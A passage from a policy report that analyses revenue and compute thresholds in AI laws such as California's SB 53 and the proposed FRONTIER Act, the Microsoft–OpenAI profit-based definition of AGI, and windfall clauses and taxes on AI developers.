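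The gap affects independent developers whose capable models earn them little. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. It earns $80 million a year from its own service, while unrelated hosts earn $2 billion by selling access to the same model. The hosts' revenue doesn't count, so the start-up has to publish the model's release date and intended uses, but not how it assessed catastrophic risks. A closed developer with an equally capable model and $2 billion in sales would also have to publish how it assessed those risks.

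A company that never releases its models has even fewer duties. Suppose investors give a start-up $3 billion to build an automated AI researcher for its own use. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report only when it makes a model available to others, so this company would never have to. It wouldn't have to tell the state about risks from internal use either, because that duty applies only to large developers. It would still have to report serious incidents, but California would otherwise learn little about a model that could be more capable than any on sale.

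### Reasons for using revenue

Revenue thresholds are meant mainly to spare small firms. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue from a developer at California's $500 million threshold and 25% from one with sales of $20 million. Lawmakers raised that threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill partly because it exempted smaller companies, which Anthropic considered less likely to develop powerful models.

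A developer's ability to pay also matters, regardless of what its revenue indicates about its models' capabilities. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. California's SB 53 describes the companies in its upper tier as "well-resourced", so the state is using revenue mainly to judge what a developer can afford and computing power to judge what its models might do.

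Revenue is also easy to check, because accountants already audit it and a developer knows last year's total before it starts training a new model. Accounting choices could still decide a close case. If a developer's only sales are $600 million through cloud partners that keep 20%, its revenue is $600 million under gross reporting but $480 million under net. The phrase "gross revenues" suggests the larger figure, but neither law defines the phrase.

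Using the previous year's revenue also delays the heavier duties. A developer that launches its first model in February 2027 and sells $3 billion of access by December doesn't count as large until January 2028. At the recent pace, open-weight rivals will probably have matched that first model by then.

Several industry groups argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size." They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. These groups represent many large companies, which had an interest in seeing smaller rivals covered too. But the experts whom California's governor had asked to study the question also warned that thresholds based on a company's size could miss important developers and catch big firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

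DeepSeek is a less clear example than it seems, because it shares an owner with the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count toward the threshold. The objection still becomes stronger if open-weight competition keeps pushing prices down. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might then require another law.

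### Tests of computing power, capability and spending

A test based on training compute doesn't depend on what a developer charges or whether it sells anything. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, which weakens the test. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below California's threshold and barely above the European Union's, which DLA Piper (2025) gives as 10^25.

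Distillation, a cheap way to copy a model, creates a similar gap. The original RAISE Act counted a distilled model as a frontier model if distilling it took more than $5 million of computing. But a company that had spent only $10 million in total would not have had a large developer's duties. The amended act has no separate rule for distilled models.

Measuring capability directly would solve both problems, but a developer can't know how a model will score before training it. Regulators would also have to choose the tests, replace them as models improve, and gain access to unreleased models.

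The European Union's AI Act uses a default threshold of 10^25 operations, but regulators can also consider benchmark results, training costs, energy use and the number of users. One criterion is at least 10,000 registered business users. Falling prices don't weaken this criterion because it counts customers rather than their payments. It works less well for open-weight models, which people can download and run without registering.

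The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, uses a combination of computing power, revenue and spending to determine which developers it covers. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that an earlier draft would have let a rich company with no revenue train frontier models without any duties under the bill. The essay calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

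The bill closes this loophole by setting no revenue requirement for its lowest tier. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to disclose information and report incidents from the day it passes that threshold. The bill also tests spending on AI development. Its top tier, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion, covers roughly five companies, which would have to hire licensed outside organizations to assess them continually.

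*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, describes a Commerce Department official's power to raise the thresholds. Raising them would help if inflation or growth brought too many companies under the Act, but if AI became transformative while its developers earned little, the revenue threshold would need to be lower.

The table compares how each test would work in two situations where capability brings in little revenue.

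| Test | Capable open-weight model with small sales | Model used only by its developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Misses it unless the developer has rich affiliates | Misses it unless the developer has other income | Depends on prices and business model |
| Training compute | Covers it if training was large enough | Covers it if training was large enough | Misses efficient training and distillation |
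| Measured capability | Covers it | Covers it if regulators have access | Gives no answer before training |
| Number of users | Hard to apply, since downloaders don't register | Misses it | Measures popularity more than risk |
| Revenue or development spending | Covers it if development was expensive | Covers it if development was expensive | Misses cheap imitation |

The last row applies only if passing either threshold is enough. If a developer had to pass both, the test would miss every company that the revenue test misses. California's upper tier has this problem because a developer must exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds.

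LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee in September. A separate House draft from June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so overriding the state laws would not have removed the revenue test. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

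California may change its test sooner. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how simple each definition is, how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature would have to pass any change.

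### Microsoft, OpenAI and $100 billion in profits

The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in total profits, the most that its early investors were entitled to receive. Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's newer technology. The contract was private, so its exact wording is uncertain.

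Profits of that size would have been poor evidence of AGI, since Google has long earned huge profits from advertising without it. Decoupling causes the opposite error, in which a company has AGI but fails the profit test. Suppose OpenAI built AI that could do most office work, but competition held its revenue to $20 billion a year and its profit to $2 billion. It would take 50 years to earn $100 billion in profit. OpenAI might have argued that its systems were *able* to generate more, but Microsoft could have replied that no system can generate large profits when rivals sell an equally good one at cost.

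The companies moved away from this test in stages. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. If the panel confirmed the claim, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, but Microsoft would still keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. A joint statement in February 2026 left the definition of AGI and the verification process unchanged.

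The latest agreement, from April 2026, instead sets an end date for revenue sharing. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* states that payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any practical effect. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before calculating what the companies owe each other.

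An end date avoids arguments about capability, but Microsoft's income still depends on OpenAI's sales. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, it would pay $10 billion a year and reach the reported cap of $38 billion in just under four years. If its revenue were half that, Microsoft would receive only $20 billion over four years, however capable the models had become.

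### The windfall clause and taxes on developers

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. It defines these as profits that a company "could not earn without achieving fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities." *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the trigger as yearly profits above "a substantial fraction of the world's total economic output". Companies would choose whether to sign, but the promise would then bind them. No leading developer is publicly known to have signed such a promise.

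Companies would make such a promise before anyone knew which of them, if any, would earn the money. Promising a donation costs little when a company is unlikely to have to pay it, and a company with a windfall could easily afford it. The trigger also wouldn't affect ordinary companies, since hardly any business could reach it without a major breakthrough.

However, AI could transform the economy without any company reaching the trigger. Let c be the share of AI's yearly gain that one company keeps as profit, V the gain, and Y₀ what world output would be without AI. If all of the gain counts as output, the company's profit as a fraction of world output is:

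c × V / (Y₀ + V)

A company's income from AI is a smaller share of world output than of the gain from AI, because world output includes the gain plus everything that would have been produced without it. A company that keeps 1% of the gain can therefore never reach a threshold of 1% of world output, no matter how large the gain becomes.

Even a somewhat larger share would rarely be enough. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the gain from their innovations. If a single company kept that much of the entire gain from AI, and world output without AI were $120 trillion, it would reach the 1% threshold only when AI added $100 trillion a year. If four companies split the 2.2% equally, none of them would ever reach the threshold.

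A company could reach the windfall clause's threshold if it had a monopoly. *Democratising AI* says the clause is worth considering partly because developers might earn monopoly profits that taxes don't adequately capture. If developers compete fiercely, much of the gain reaches the public through lower prices, so there is less need to redistribute profits. But lower prices do little for someone who has lost their job to AI and has no other income. Sharing AI profits is meant partly to help such people, and the clause would provide no money for this if competition kept profits below the threshold.

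Profits could also go to companies that never signed the clause. If only model developers had signed, it would collect nothing from Nvidia, whose operating profit at its latest quarterly rate is about $310 billion a year, or 0.26% of a world output of $120 trillion. That is well below a 1% threshold, but far closer to it than any independent AI developer's profit.

A special tax on frontier developers would have the same weakness. In the two invented economies from the start of the report, a 5% tax on developers' revenue would raise $10 billion in Case A and $1 billion in Case B, although AI's benefits are equally large in both. Broader taxes on company profits, wages and consumption would collect more in Case B, because they also apply to chipmakers, application companies and the businesses that use AI. Even these taxes would miss what people gain from free chatbots, because there is no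 payment to tax.
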